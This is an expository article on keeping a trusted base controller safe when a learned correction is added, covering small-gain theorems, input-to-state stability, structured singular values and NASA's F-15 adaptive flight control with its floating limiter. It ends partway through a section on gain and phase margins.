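# Preserving a trusted base policy's safety when a learned correction is added on top

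## A trusted policy, a learned correction, and what it means to stay safe

In control engineering and machine learning, a policy is a rule that turns what a system observes into what it does next. Aircraft autopilots and warehouse robots run on policies. A language model is also a policy, which observes the text so far and acts by choosing the next word. Engineers often have a policy whose behaviour they trust, because they have proved something about it or have run it for years, and they want to improve it with machine learning without losing that trust. So they keep the old policy and add something learned to it, such as a small extra movement on a robot arm, a neural network in a flight computer, or a further round of training on a language model. They then need to know whether the combined system is still safe, and how much the addition can change the original behaviour before it isn't.

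The *base policy* is the trusted original. The *correction* is whatever learning adds to it or changes in it, and the correction's *authority* is how much it can change what the base policy does. The oldest tools for this problem come from robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to keep working when the model behind them is somewhat wrong. One of these tools, the small-gain theorem, gives a condition under which two stable systems remain stable when connected in a loop. The theorem is older than most of the learning methods that now require it.

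### Policies, loops and disturbances

A car's cruise control is a policy that reads the car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver has set, and adjusts the throttle. In symbols, the car has a state x (its speed), the policy π gives an action u = π(x) (a throttle position), and the car's physics f determine the next state, f(x, u). The policy then acts on that new state. A policy can also involve chance, in which case π(u | x) is the probability of action u in state x. Language models work this way.

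In their textbook on feedback systems, Åström and Murray (2006) define feedback as two systems connected so that each influences the other, forming a closed loop. The loop is open if the connection is cut, as when a car's throttle stays at one position whatever the car does. A disturbance is an outside influence that the policy does not choose, such as a hill or a gust of wind. In the textbook's simulation, a car travelling at about 20 metres per second meets a slope of 4 degrees. The controller opens the throttle from 0.17 of its range to nearly full, keeps the speed error below 1 metre per second, and has the car back at its set speed after 20 seconds.

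A loop like this is stable, meaning that a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded error. Asymptotic stability is stronger and also requires the state to return to its target. Simulating one hill proves neither property, since there are infinitely many hills and starting speeds. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path the system can take. A ball in a bowl with friction loses energy until it rests at the bottom, so we can tell where it will end up without tracing its path. For a car with speed error e, the simplest candidate is V = e². If the controller shrinks the error at a rate of k times its current size, V shrinks at the rate 2kV from any starting speed. A proof of this kind, with its constants and assumptions written out, is called a certificate.

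### A stable system can still do something forbidden

A car on cruise control slightly overshoots its set speed at the top of a climb because the throttle is still open from the hill. A driver who sets the control exactly to the legal limit will therefore briefly break the limit at the top of every hill. The control loop is stable, which guarantees that the speed will return to the setting but doesn't restrict the speeds the car passes through on the way.

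A controller can meet its performance goal perfectly and still do something much more dangerous than speeding a little. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) considers a car that has to hold a set speed and also keep its distance from the car in front. The speed goal has the Lyapunov function V = (v − v_set)², where v is the car's speed. The distance goal is the condition h ≥ 0, where h = D − τv, D is the distance to the car ahead and τ is the required time gap. For example, if the car is travelling at its set speed of 25 metres per second and the required time gap is 1.8 seconds, it must stay at least 45 metres back. If a lorry 60 metres ahead is doing 20 metres per second, an ordinary cruise control, which does not measure D, will cross that limit after 3 seconds and hit the lorry after 12. V stays at zero, its best possible value, until the crash.

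Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the distinction between safety and liveness to computer science. Leslie Lamport introduced safety in 1977 as the property that "bad" things do not happen in a program, while liveness means that good things eventually do. For a car, keeping its distance is a safety property and reaching a target speed is a liveness property. Formally, safety means that a system starting inside a set of permitted states never leaves it. Control theorists call such a set forward invariant. Neither property implies the other. For example, a parked car can keep its distance forever without reaching its target speed.

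A proof of stability can also prove safety. If V always falls, the system cannot leave any region of the form "V at most c". When such a region lies entirely within the permitted states, the stability proof also shows that the system stays safe from every starting state in that region. But as Ames and colleagues point out, the condition also prevents the system from leaving any smaller region of the same form, which safety does not require. A bound that forbids a good deal of harmless behaviour in this way is called *conservative*, and most of the bounds available for learned corrections are conservative.

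When a policy involves chance, we often cannot guarantee that the forbidden thing never happens. A workable definition of safety is then that it happens with at most a stated small probability.

### Three forms of correction

The most direct way to correct a base policy is to add a learned action to its output. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) describes the standard scheme of residual reinforcement learning, in which the robot executes the sum of the commands from a hand-built controller and a learned *residual policy*. The robot system in *Residual Compliant Policy* (2026) instead uses a neural network trained on demonstrations as its base policy. This network is frozen while the residual policy is trained in simulation. The final layer of the residual network starts at zero, so at the start of training the robot does exactly what the base policy does.

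A learned correction's authority can be limited in two ways. An amplitude limit caps the correction at a fixed size in every state, say a tenth of full throttle. A gain limit caps it in proportion to the system's distance from its target. Far from the target, the gain limit may allow a larger correction than the amplitude limit does. Close to the target, the gain limit forces the correction towards zero, while the amplitude limit still allows a tenth of full throttle, which can push the system away from the target.

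If the base policy draws its actions at random, a second route is to let learning change the probabilities of actions without adding anything to the actions themselves. One measure of the correction's authority is the largest ratio between an action's new probability and its old one. Another is the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of that ratio over the actions the new policy takes: the sum over actions of π_new · ln(π_new / π_base). Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, note that two common reinforcement learning algorithms, TRPO and PPO, use KL divergence to restrain each update. A limit on this average can allow a much larger increase in rare actions than a limit on the maximum ratio. If the base policy takes a forbidden action once in a thousand decisions, a cap of 2 on the ratio holds the new rate to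 two in a thousand. Even a KL limit of 0.01 nats allows about eight in a thousand, because a rare action contributes little to the average.

The last form of correction changes the model's weights, as fine-tuning a language model does. Its authority is the distance between the old weights and the new, such as the square root of the summed squared changes. This limit is the easiest to enforce and the hardest to interpret, because you can't tell from the distance alone how far the model's actions will move. One change can leave behaviour untouched while another of the same size removes trained safety behaviour, as has happened with some fine-tuned language models. Relating the distance to safety also requires a bound on how fast the safety measure changes as the weights move. Cao and colleagues concede that such bounds are difficult to compute exactly for neural networks. They estimate them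 from recent updates and raise the estimate whenever an observation contradicts it.

Designers can choose where to add a correction separately from how to limit it. Cao and colleagues' controller adds a learned action to a certified base action, and limits this correction by constraining the weights of the network that produces it.

### What a guarantee has to cover

Suppose we have evidence that the base policy is safe, and a limit ε on the correction's authority. What can we conclude about the combined system for *every* correction within ε, including the worst one? The worst case matters because nobody knows in advance what a network will learn. A bound over all corrections within ε holds before training begins and doesn't require inspecting the learned correction.

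The evidence about the base policy has to show that it is safe with some margin. If it only just avoids the forbidden states, there may be no positive ε that works. A Lyapunov function V makes the margin measurable. Suppose that under the base policy V falls at each step by at least α, which depends on the distance to the target, and that one unit of extra action can raise the next value of V by at most L. A correction of size δ then raises that value by at most Lδ, so V still falls as long as Lδ is smaller than α. The general condition in Cao and colleagues is that V must keep falling by at least (1 − γ)α, for some γ below 1, so the correction may use up at most a fraction γ of the base policy's margin. In the simple case above, that gives δ ≤ γα/L. Since α goes to zero at the target, the permitted correction does too, so their controller switches off the learned part in a small region around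 the target.

The condition has to hold at every state in the certified region, but a computer can check only some of them. In practice, Cao and colleagues check each update on a finite set of safety-critical simulated runs, which they describe as a stand-in for exhaustive verification. In their simplest experiment, a network has to learn a wavy curve while its output stays between −1.4 and 1.4 for all inputs from −3 to 3. The algorithm enforces the limit at 64 evenly spaced inputs, about 0.095 apart, and they report no violation. But a curve whose slope reaches 11, as the target's does, could satisfy the limit at two neighbouring inputs and exceed it by about 0.5 between them. With a proven bound on the slope, the 64 checks would prove a somewhat weaker limit for the whole range.

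Much published work makes only the weaker claim that the corrections tried so far were safe, and some papers acknowledge this. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) adds a residual to a frozen robot policy through a gate between 0 and 1, a bounded confidence term and a fixed gain, all of which appear to limit how much the residual can change the robot's actions. In tests, the residual did not interfere while the robot was working normally, but the paper explicitly claims no formal guarantee of safety or stability. Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that, for AI systems generally, evaluations and red teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) have the same limitation, because they give evidence under specific conditions and no proof beyond them.

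Test results are still useful. A thousand independent trials without a failure support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.3%. That figure applies only to the correction tested, under conditions like those of the trials. Retraining with another random seed produces a new correction, and the trials don't establish its failure rate. A worst-case bound covers the new correction too, but it may rule out thousands of harmless corrections, and its constants are only as good as the system model used to derive them. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* describes an example of this tradeoff in robotics, in which one group protected the base controller's guarantees by allowing only a linear residual, and so gave up much of the improvement that learning could have brought.

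### Why a small correction can have a large effect

In a single decision, a small change to the action usually causes a small change in the result. In a loop, the changed action also changes the next state. The policy and the correction both respond to that state, and their responses change the state after it, so the original change can shrink or grow as it goes around the loop. Åström and Murray give an example of two nearly identical processes. Both settle at 100 times their input with a lag of one second, but the second has two further lags of a fortieth of a second each. Given the same input, their outputs are barely distinguishable. With a simple feedback loop around each, the first settles, while the second oscillates about seven times a second, in swings that double roughly every half second.

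A learned policy's errors can also compound when the system itself is stable. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies learners that copy an expert from recordings, in systems where the effect of any push dies away exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control. It proves that for some of these systems, every smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in operation that exceed its errors on the recordings by a factor exponential in the length of the task. This is because the recordings fit two different systems, and no such imitator can match the expert on the recordings and also stabilise both systems. When the actions are discrete, like words, earlier theory shows that the errors grow at most polynomially with length, provided that the learner can match the expert closely in a strict sense.

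In their simulation, random inputs, and no input at all, did worse than the learned policies at first but better in the end. A stable system absorbs random noise, which does not depend on the state. The error of a learned policy does depend on the state, so it creates another feedback path, and the stability of the original loop does not guarantee stability once that path is added. A learned correction creates the same kind of path. Whether it is harmless depends on both its size and its gain, the largest factor by which it can amplify the signal that the loop feeds it.

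## A one-variable feedback loop and the small-gain theorem

A loop whose state is a single number is enough to show how a guarantee weakens as a correction gains authority. Suppose the state x changes at each step according to

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t),

where u is the policy's action and w is a disturbance of at most 0.1 in either direction. The system is safe as long as x stays between −1 and 1. With no control at all, an error grows by a fifth at every step. The base policy u = −0.7x changes the equation to x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t), so errors halve at every step instead. A steady disturbance of 0.1 then pushes the state from zero towards 0.2 and no further, because at 0.2 the halving takes away exactly what the disturbance adds.

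Adding a learned correction v to the base action changes the loop to x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + v(t) + w(t). Under the base policy alone, the state uses only a fifth of the safe range, which leaves room for v. How large v can safely be depends on how strongly the loop amplifies it.

### Gain

Calculating a system's gain requires a measure of signal size. *Input–Output Stability* (Teel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2011) uses a signal's peak when the problem has amplitude limits and its energy when the problem has energy limits. In discrete time, the energy measure is the square root of the sum of the squared values. A system has finite gain if there is a constant γ such that, up to any moment, the size of the output is at most γ times the size of the input. The gain is the smallest such γ.

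In the base loop, the input is the sum of v and w, and the output is the state. Starting from zero, a steady input of 1 takes the state to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and so on towards 2. No input with a peak of 1 can push the state past 2, because the loop halves the effect of each input at every later step, and 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. So the gain is 2, and it happens to be 2 under the energy measure as well. If |v| is at most g|x| in every state, the correction's gain is at most g.

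### The theorem and its proof

Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, proved that a feedback loop is bounded if the gain around it is less than one. Teel and colleagues' modern statement of the small-gain theorem requires that both systems in the loop have finite gain, that the product of their gains is less than one, and that the loop is well defined. *Frequency-Domain Representation of First-Order Methods* (2021) states the same theorem for discrete-time signals, like those here.

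The last condition means that, for any outside inputs, some set of signals satisfies the equations of both systems at once. Two systems that copy their input to their output don't meet this condition when connected in a loop. With outside inputs d₁ and d₂, the first output must equal d₁ plus the second, and the second must equal d₂ plus the first, which is possible only if d₁ and d₂ sum to zero. The one-variable loop meets the condition because v takes a step to affect x, so the current values always determine the next state.

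The proof takes a few lines. Start the loop at zero, run it up to some time T, and let X be the largest value of |x| so far. The base loop's gain of 2 gives X ≤ 2(V + 0.1), where V is the largest value of |v|. The limit on the correction gives V ≤ gX. Putting the second inequality into the first gives

X ≤ 2gX + 0.2, and therefore X ≤ 0.2/(1 − 2g) = 0.1/(0.5 − g),

provided that 2g is less than one. Moving 2gX to the left-hand side requires X to be finite, which is why the argument stops the clock at T. But T doesn't appear in the result, so the bound holds forever. Another way to see it is to follow a single disturbance. Each time its effect passes through the correction and back into the state, it returns at no more than 2g times its previous size. If g is 0.25, the echoes are at most a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and together they at most double the effect of the disturbance.

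According to *The Legacy of George Zames* (1998), an essay by his friends, Zames took the underlying mathematics, the contraction mapping principle, from a graduate course at MIT. The principle is that a map that brings all points closer together by at least a fixed factor has exactly one fixed point. Zames was mainly interested in systems that engineers could model only imprecisely, and he hoped to predict their behaviour from coarse information. The proof above assumes very little about the correction, which may be nonlinear, have memory, or change over time, as long as its gain is at most g.

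### Two limits on the same loop

The loop is stable for every correction with g below 0.5, but it stops being safe at g = 0.4, where the bound 0.1/(0.5 − g) reaches 1, the edge of the safe range. The table compares this gain limit with an amplitude limit, which keeps |v| at or below a fixed number r in every state. Then V ≤ r, and the first inequality in the proof gives X ≤ 2(0.1 + r).

| Value of g or r | Bound on the state, gain limit g | Bound on the state, amplitude limit r |
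|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.45 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | none | 1.2 |

These bounds are exact for the worst correction. With v = 0.45x, the loop multiplies the state by 0.95 at each step, and a steady disturbance of 0.1 pushes the state out of the safe range on the fourteenth step and then towards 2. At g = 0.4, a state that starts anywhere in the safe range stays there, because even from the edge the next state is at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1.

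With either limit set to 0.4, the bound on the state reaches the edge of the safe range, because both limits allow the same push at |x| = 1. Under the amplitude limit, every extra 0.1 of authority adds 0.2 to the bound. Under the gain limit, the bound doubles each time the gap between the limit and 0.5 halves. If the limit is set to 0.4 but the correction is 10% stronger than intended, the state will reach at most 1.08 under the amplitude limit, but could reach 1.67 under the gain limit.

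Near the target, the gain limit is safer, because a correction with only an amplitude limit can hold the state at 2r indefinitely, even after the disturbance stops. Many learned corrections need a mixture of the two limits. A network that outputs 0.05 when x is zero doesn't satisfy |v| ≤ g|x| for any g. If it satisfies |v| ≤ g|x| + r, the same proof gives the bound (0.1 + r)/(0.5 − g). For example, g = 0.25 and r = 0.05 keep the state within 0.6.

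### Tight for the worst correction, loose for most others

The correction v = 0.5x has a gain of exactly 0.5. It turns the loop into x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t), in which disturbances accumulate without decaying. A steady disturbance of 0.1 takes the state past 1 on the eleventh step, and the state keeps growing. The theorem's limit of 0.5 therefore can't be any higher when only the correction's gain is known.

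The same holds for linear systems in general. Control theorists have long known that if a linear base loop violates the small-gain condition, some correction of the permitted gain makes it unstable, so the condition is necessary in that sense. *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps* (Khong and van der Schaft, 2017) extends this result to a class of linear base systems that change over time, with corrections that may be nonlinear.

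However, the theorem can be much too strict for a particular correction. Take v = −kx, which pushes the state towards zero when k is positive. The loop becomes x(t+1) = (0.5 − k)x(t) + w(t), which is stable for every k between −0.5 and 1.5. The upper end of this range is three times the theorem's limit. The best correction is k = 0.5, which cancels the state's influence on the next state, leaving x(t+1) = w(t), and halves the base policy's error from 0.2 to 0.1. Its gain of 0.5 is exactly at the theorem's limit, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it. The strictness matters little in this example, since k = 0.4 is within the limit and reduces the error to 0.11.

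The theorem is strict partly because it has to cover corrections that arrive late. A late correction can add to the error because the state has changed by the time it arrives. If v responds to the previous state instead of the current one, so that v(t) = −kx(t−1), the loop becomes unstable at k = 1. With a delay of two steps, the limit is about 0.78, and it falls towards 0.5 as the delay grows. Keeping k below 0.5 is therefore safe for any delay, but using a value between 0.5 and 1.5 requires knowing the correction's timing as well as its sign.

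### Using the correction's sign

Zames's 1966 paper already contained a way to use more information. Its second theorem concerns conic relations, in which the graph of output against input lies between two straight lines. In the one-variable loop, suppose that v always lies between 0.5x and −1.5x. The middle of that cone is −0.5x, so we can write v = −0.5x + v′, where |v′| is at most |x|. Moving the −0.5x into the base policy leaves x(t+1) = v′(t) + w(t). The gain from v′ to the state is now 1, so the ordinary small-gain theorem allows v′ any gain below 1. This recovers the full range of k from −0.5 to 1.5. It also covers nonlinear and time-varying corrections, as long as |v′| ≤ c|x| for some fixed c < 1.

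Integral quadratic constraints generalise this idea. A quadratic constraint is an inequality in squares and products of signals that is true of the correction. A gain limit is one example, g²x² − v² ≥ 0. The constraint is integral if it only has to hold in total over time, apart from a stored amount like the energy in a spring. That lets it describe corrections with memory. In the simplest version of the method, an engineer tries to show that the constraints force a Lyapunov function to fall. For the one-variable loop without disturbances, V = x² changes at each step by

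(0.5x + v)² − x² = (v + 1.5x)(v − 0.5x).

The product is negative exactly when v lies strictly between −1.5x and 0.5x. If we know only the gain limit, g must be below 0.5 to guarantee that V falls. If we also know that v never pushes the state away from zero, V falls whenever |v| is less than 1.5|x|.

*Analysis of Uncertain Systems*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Megretski, 2004), describes how to do this for larger systems. The engineer collects constraints that are true of the system's parts, and a computer searches for non-negative weights under which the weighted sum of the constraints implies a bound on the output. If the search and a final check on the stored energy both succeed, the result is a certificate. A failed search doesn't prove that the loop is unstable, since the engineer may only need to supply more constraints. The notes also give an example, a second-order system with a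 gain of 1, in which knowing the sign helps even more than it does here. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for corrections with a gain below 1, but the loop is stable under constant negative feedback of any strength.

A learned correction gets this extra room only if its sign is guaranteed. Training for good performance may produce a network that usually opposes the error, but if the network reinforces the error in even one region of states, it is outside the cone. The limit in that region is again 0.5, or 0.4 if the system has to stay safe.

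### Using the correction's structure

When a system has several inputs and outputs, it also helps to know which signals the correction can connect. Doyle, Wall and Stein (1982), in *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty*, introduced the structured singular value, written μ, which uses this information. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define μ as the reciprocal of the size of the smallest correction with the permitted structure that destabilises the loop. If the correction can connect every input to every output, μ equals the ordinary gain and the test reduces to the small-gain theorem. Restricting these connections lowers μ or leaves it unchanged, so the test may allow a larger correction.

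Megretski gives an example that amounts to a two-channel system. At a given frequency, a push in either channel comes back in the same channel at full size but a quarter of a cycle out of step. A push in the second channel also reaches the first, multiplied by 100. The gain of the whole system is about 100, so the small-gain theorem limits corrections to a gain of about 0.01. The dangerous kind of correction reads the first channel and acts on the second, which closes a loop through the factor of 100. If each correction acts only on the channel it reads, that loop doesn't exist and the limit rises to 1. If the corrections also can't shift a signal in time, they can't destabilise the system at any size, because the signal returning around each loop stays a quarter of a cycle out of step.

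Computing μ exactly is NP-hard in general, so engineers compute an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound gives a guaranteed limit. A large lower bound usually comes with a specific correction that destabilises the loop, so it shows where the guarantee can't be extended. Packard and Doyle's upper bound involves changing the units of the channels. In Megretski's example, a suitable choice of units for the second channel makes the factor of 100 as small as you like without changing the size of corrections that stay within one channel, and the upper bound falls to 1.

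A typical neural network reads every sensor and drives every actuator, so it lacks the structure needed to get a larger limit from μ. Designers who want that limit have to build the structure in, for instance by giving each channel its own network that reads only that channel.

### Input-to-state stability

In the one-variable loop, the bound on the state grew linearly with the amplitude limit r. A nonlinear base loop can be stable and still have no such bound. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* gives the example of a system whose state x changes at the rate −arctan(x) + u. With u = 0, the state returns to zero from any starting point. But the arctangent never exceeds about 1.57, so under a constant input of 2 the state grows without bound.

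The same thing can happen with a realistic controller. Sontag describes a robot arm that turns about a pivot while its hand slides in and out. A standard controller brings the arm to any fixed target, but certain bounded, moving targets cause a resonance that makes the arm's state grow without limit. In the equations, moving the target has the same effect as adding a force or torque to the controller's output. So some bounded corrections also make the state grow without limit, even though the base policy is stable when the target is fixed.

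Input-to-state stability (ISS) is the property that rules this out. For the one-variable loop, the state at any time satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ 0.5ᵗ|x(0)| + 2 × (the peak of |v + w|).

The first term is the fading effect of the starting state, and the second is the lasting effect of the input. ISS keeps this form but allows nonlinear functions in place of the linear ones. It requires |x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(peak input), where β grows with the starting state and fades to zero over time. The gain γ is now a function that rises continuously from zero, instead of a number. Sontag also gives an equivalent test, which is that the system has a Lyapunov function whose rate of change is at most −α(|x|) + γ(|u|), for some functions α and γ that rise from zero without limit. Such a Lyapunov function falls whenever the state is large compared with the input.

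Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994) proved the corresponding small-gain theorem in *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*. Instead of multiplying two gains, as Zames did, they apply one gain function to the output of the other and require the result to be smaller than the starting value. *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory* (2024) presents later versions for networks of ISS systems, including infinite networks.

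If the correction's size is at most x², the small-gain condition becomes 2s² < s, because the base loop's gain function is 2s. This holds only for s below 0.5. Without disturbances, a state that starts within 0.5 of zero returns to zero. With v = x² and a steady disturbance of 0.05, a state that starts at zero settles at about 0.14. Doubling the disturbance to 0.1 drives the state out of the safe range on the thirteenth step, and it never returns. The guarantee therefore holds only for limited disturbances and a limited region of states, and examining the correction only near zero would not reveal these limits.

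An ISS proof may also fail to provide a usable limit on the correction's authority. Sontag explains that the theory is about whether gain functions exist, not their exact values. Their existence is enough to show that some positive amount of authority is safe, but an engineer also needs to know how much. Grüne (2002) developed a variant of ISS that yields numerical stability margins and a quantitative small-gain theorem for nonlinear systems.

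### The two gains an engineer has to know

To apply the small-gain theorem to a learned correction, an engineer needs a limit on the correction's gain that holds in every state and a proven upper bound on the gain of the base loop.

Limiting the correction's size can be quite easy when the controller can measure the state. Software can clip the network's output so that its size never exceeds 0.4|x|, whatever the network has learned. If the measured state can be wrong by 0.05, the error can add as much as 0.035 to the disturbance through the base policy and 0.05g through the correction, which lowers the largest safe g from 0.4 to about 0.35.

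Errors in the model of the system use up the same allowance. If the factor of 1.2 in the original equation is really 1.3, the difference acts as a correction with a gain of 0.1, which leaves only 0.3 for the learned correction. Teel and colleagues treat slow actuators in this way, using the small-gain theorem to calculate how short an actuator's lag must be for the control loop to remain stable.

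The base loop's gain is harder to obtain when the base policy is itself a neural network, or when people trust it only because it has worked for years. For a stable linear system, the gain in the energy measure is its largest amplification of a sine wave, over all frequencies, which is easy to calculate. Teel and colleagues show that a nonlinear system has a finite gain if its equations have bounded derivatives everywhere and its state, without input, decays exponentially from every starting point. Years of operation near the usual conditions don't establish either property.

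Experiments on the base loop can only give a lower bound on its gain, because the worst input may be one that nobody tried. Suppose an engineer pushes the one-variable loop with +1 and −1 on alternate steps. The state settles into swinging between about +0.67 and −0.67, which suggests a gain of 0.67 and therefore a stability limit of 1.5 on the correction's gain. The true gain is 2, but it appears only when the pushes all go the same way. The correction v = x has a gain of 1, well within the estimated limit, yet it would make the state grow by half at every step.

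## NASA's F-15 with a neural network of limited authority

In 2006, test pilots at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California began flying an F-15 whose flight controls included a neural network that learned during flight. The project, called the Intelligent Flight Control System, aimed to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. The base policy was a conventional controller, and the correction was the network's output. The aircraft, an NF-15B, was a heavily modified early F-15 with two small extra wings, called canards, ahead of the main wing. It had no mechanical link between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. For the tests, software simulated a failure by holding one surface still or by moving the canards incorrectly.

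### The base controller and the network

The base policy uses a method called dynamic inversion. The stick position goes into a reference model, a short set of equations for how a well-behaved aircraft would respond. These equations give a desired rotation rate and angular acceleration. The controller then works backwards through a simplified model of the real aircraft to find the surface positions that would produce that acceleration. If the model is ẋ = Ax + Bu, where x is the aircraft's state and u the surface positions, the controller sets

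u = B⁻¹(ẋ_c − Ax),

where ẋ_c is the commanded acceleration. With a perfect model, the aircraft would follow the reference exactly. No model is perfect, so a feedback term adjusts the command according to the tracking error, its sum over time and its rate of change.

Damage can make A and B wrong by far more than this feedback term can handle, and the network is meant to make up the difference by changing the commanded acceleration. Pitch, roll and yaw each have a small network, which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and adds up the results. The pitch network has seven inputs, including the base controller's own pitch command, the pitch error and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Bosworth points out in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that several of the weights act on signals the base controller already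 uses, so changing them is equivalent to changing the base controller's gains.

Eighty times a second, the learning rule changes each weight w by

−G(e·b + L·|e|·w)·dt.

In this equation, b is the input that the weight multiplies, e is a learning signal computed from the tracking error, G is the learning rate and dt is the time step. The first term moves the weight in the direction that should reduce the error. The second moves the weight back towards zero, which Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues describe as a form of damping. In their equations the controller subtracts the network's output, so a negative weight strengthens a command. For example, a weight of −0.5 on an unscaled pitch command would increase it by 50%.

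The engineers restricted the learning in two ways. They put a dead zone on the learning signal so that small errors did not change the weights, and set its size at 120% of the errors they saw when flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in the simulator with a healthy aircraft. They also capped each weight, which limits the gain on each of the network's inputs.

### One research processor and four flight computers

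The base controller ran on four redundant channels, so a fault in one could not take over the aircraft. The network ran on a single research processor with no backup. Larson, Burken and colleagues write in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that this simplified the hardware and software but added risk. In the presentation *F-15 IFCS*, Bosworth calls the arrangement a "limited authority system", with safety limits between the experimental software and the flight-critical controller.

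The worst fault the engineers considered was a hardover, in which the network's command jumps to an extreme and stays there. The caps on the weights offered no protection against it, since they ran on the same processor as the network. A hardover could overload the airframe, and switching the network off could itself jolt the aircraft. The project's pilot therefore required that a disengagement never change the vertical acceleration by more than 2 g, or the sideways acceleration by more than 0.5 g, from steady flight. (One g is the acceleration due to gravity, and an aircraft in level flight reads 1 g vertically.)

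### The hardover study

The flight computers' first safeguard was a monitor that compared measurements such as acceleration, rotation rate and angle of attack with fixed limits. If any measurement crossed its limit, the monitor disengaged the network and returned the aircraft to conventional control. Larson and colleagues tested the monitor in simulation by driving the network's pitch command to its nose-up extreme. The monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll test, the sideways acceleration never reached the monitor's limit, so the network stayed engaged. The engineers judged both results unacceptable.

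The monitor acted too late because acceleration is one of the last things to change after a control surface moves. The aircraft first begins to rotate, which raises the angle of attack and, with it, the load on the wing. By the time the load reaches 6 g, the nose is already swinging up fast, and the angle of attack keeps growing while the surfaces move back and the rotation slows.

Lowering the limit would not have solved the problem. If the hardover began in level flight, the aircraft's load factor had risen by 5 g when the network disengaged and by 9.5 g at the peak. If the overshoot always stayed in that proportion, the monitor would have to act at about 2 g to keep the peak within 2 g of level flight. It would then have disengaged the network during the 3 g and 4 g turns in the flight tests.

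The engineers instead designed a *floating limiter*, which restricts the network's command before it reaches the base controller. In the same simulated pitch hardover, the limiter held the aircraft to about 2.3 g.

### How the floating limiter works

Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, describe the limiter as a moving window around the network's command. While the command stays inside the window, it passes through unchanged, however quickly it moves. The window re-centres on the command at a limited speed. A command that moves quickly in one direction soon reaches the window's edge and can then move only as fast as the edge does. At that point the limiter also stops the learning and starts a timer. If the command is still against the edge when the timer runs out, the flight computers disengage the network. They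 disengage it immediately if the command crosses a fixed outer limit.

Larson and colleagues list settings that show how much authority this leaves the network. The network's pitch command is an angular acceleration in degrees per second squared, with a window setting of 52 and an outer limit of 300. The timer runs for a tenth of a second. Before any failure, when the network should have little to do, the window can move by only 1 unit per second. After a stabilator (one of the two horizontal tail surfaces) jams at its normal position, the window can move by 50 units per second for three seconds, and by 90 units per second after that.

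Even at the fastest of these speeds, the edge moves only 9 units before the timer runs out, so a sudden hardover can take the pitch command no more than about 61 units from where the window was centred. A command that builds up gradually can cover all 300 units in a little over three seconds. The limiter gives the network little authority over a fraction of a second and much more over several seconds. A damaged aircraft needs small, quick corrections as well as a large, steady one to hold it level. A fixed amplitude limit tight enough to make a hardover harmless would also have blocked the large, steady correction.

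Limiting the command worked because the flight computers can read it before the aircraft responds. When the network disengages, the aircraft is still close to normal flight, so the base controller has little to correct. The limiter also needs no model of the aircraft, unlike filters that predict danger before acting. The project tried to put a model of the structural loads on board as a safety monitor, but the model needed more memory than the flight control processor had. Bomben and colleagues add that it would not have been accurate enough either.

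The engineers checked the loads on the airframe by simulating each test manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting the hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. In one example with a canard failure, the aircraft peaked at 11 g without the limiter and about 2.5 g with it. The loads on the forward fuselage fell from over 200% of the design limit to well below 80%, the project's threshold for flying a test. With a jammed stabilator, the limiter reduced the peak from 8.5 g to about 2.5 g.

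The engineers tuned the limiter in the same simulator that produced these peaks, so the peaks don't prove that every hardover would stay within the pilot's limit. The restriction on the command itself is a stronger guarantee, because the redundant computers enforce it regardless of what the network has learned or how its processor fails.

Because of the limiter, pilots had to avoid pulling the stick back faster than the window could move. In a few simulations, it disengaged the network almost as soon as the network was switched on. In flight, it caused no unnecessary disengagements during normal flying but disengaged the network a few times when pilots flew aggressively.

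### Gain and phase margins

Besides sudden faults such as hardovers, the project had to examine whether a working network made the control loop more or less stable. The engineers tested this using the canards, the small surfaces ahead of the wing. Surfaces in that position tend to destabilise an aircraft, so the F-15's canards normally move with the angle of attack to cancel this effect. The test software multiplied that movement by a chosen number. A multiplier of 1 is normal, and a negative multiplier moves the canards the wrong way. At −1.75, the aircraft was barely stable without the network.

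Engineers usually describe how close a loop is to instability with two margins. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the loop's gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. In the one-variable loop x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), the policy u = −kx is stable for any k between 0.2 and 2.2. The base policy uses k = 0.7, so its gain can be multiplied by any factor between about 0.29 and 3.1. In decibels (20 times the base-10 logarithm of the factor), the margins are about −11 dB and +10 dB. The negative margin exists because this system is unstable without feedback, so too little gain makes the loop unstable, as does too much.

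A closed loop can sustain an oscillation by itself if, when the loop is cut, a sine wave sent in at one end comes out the other at the same size and exactly in step. The *phase margin* is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that would bring the returning wave into step at the frequency where it returns at the same size.

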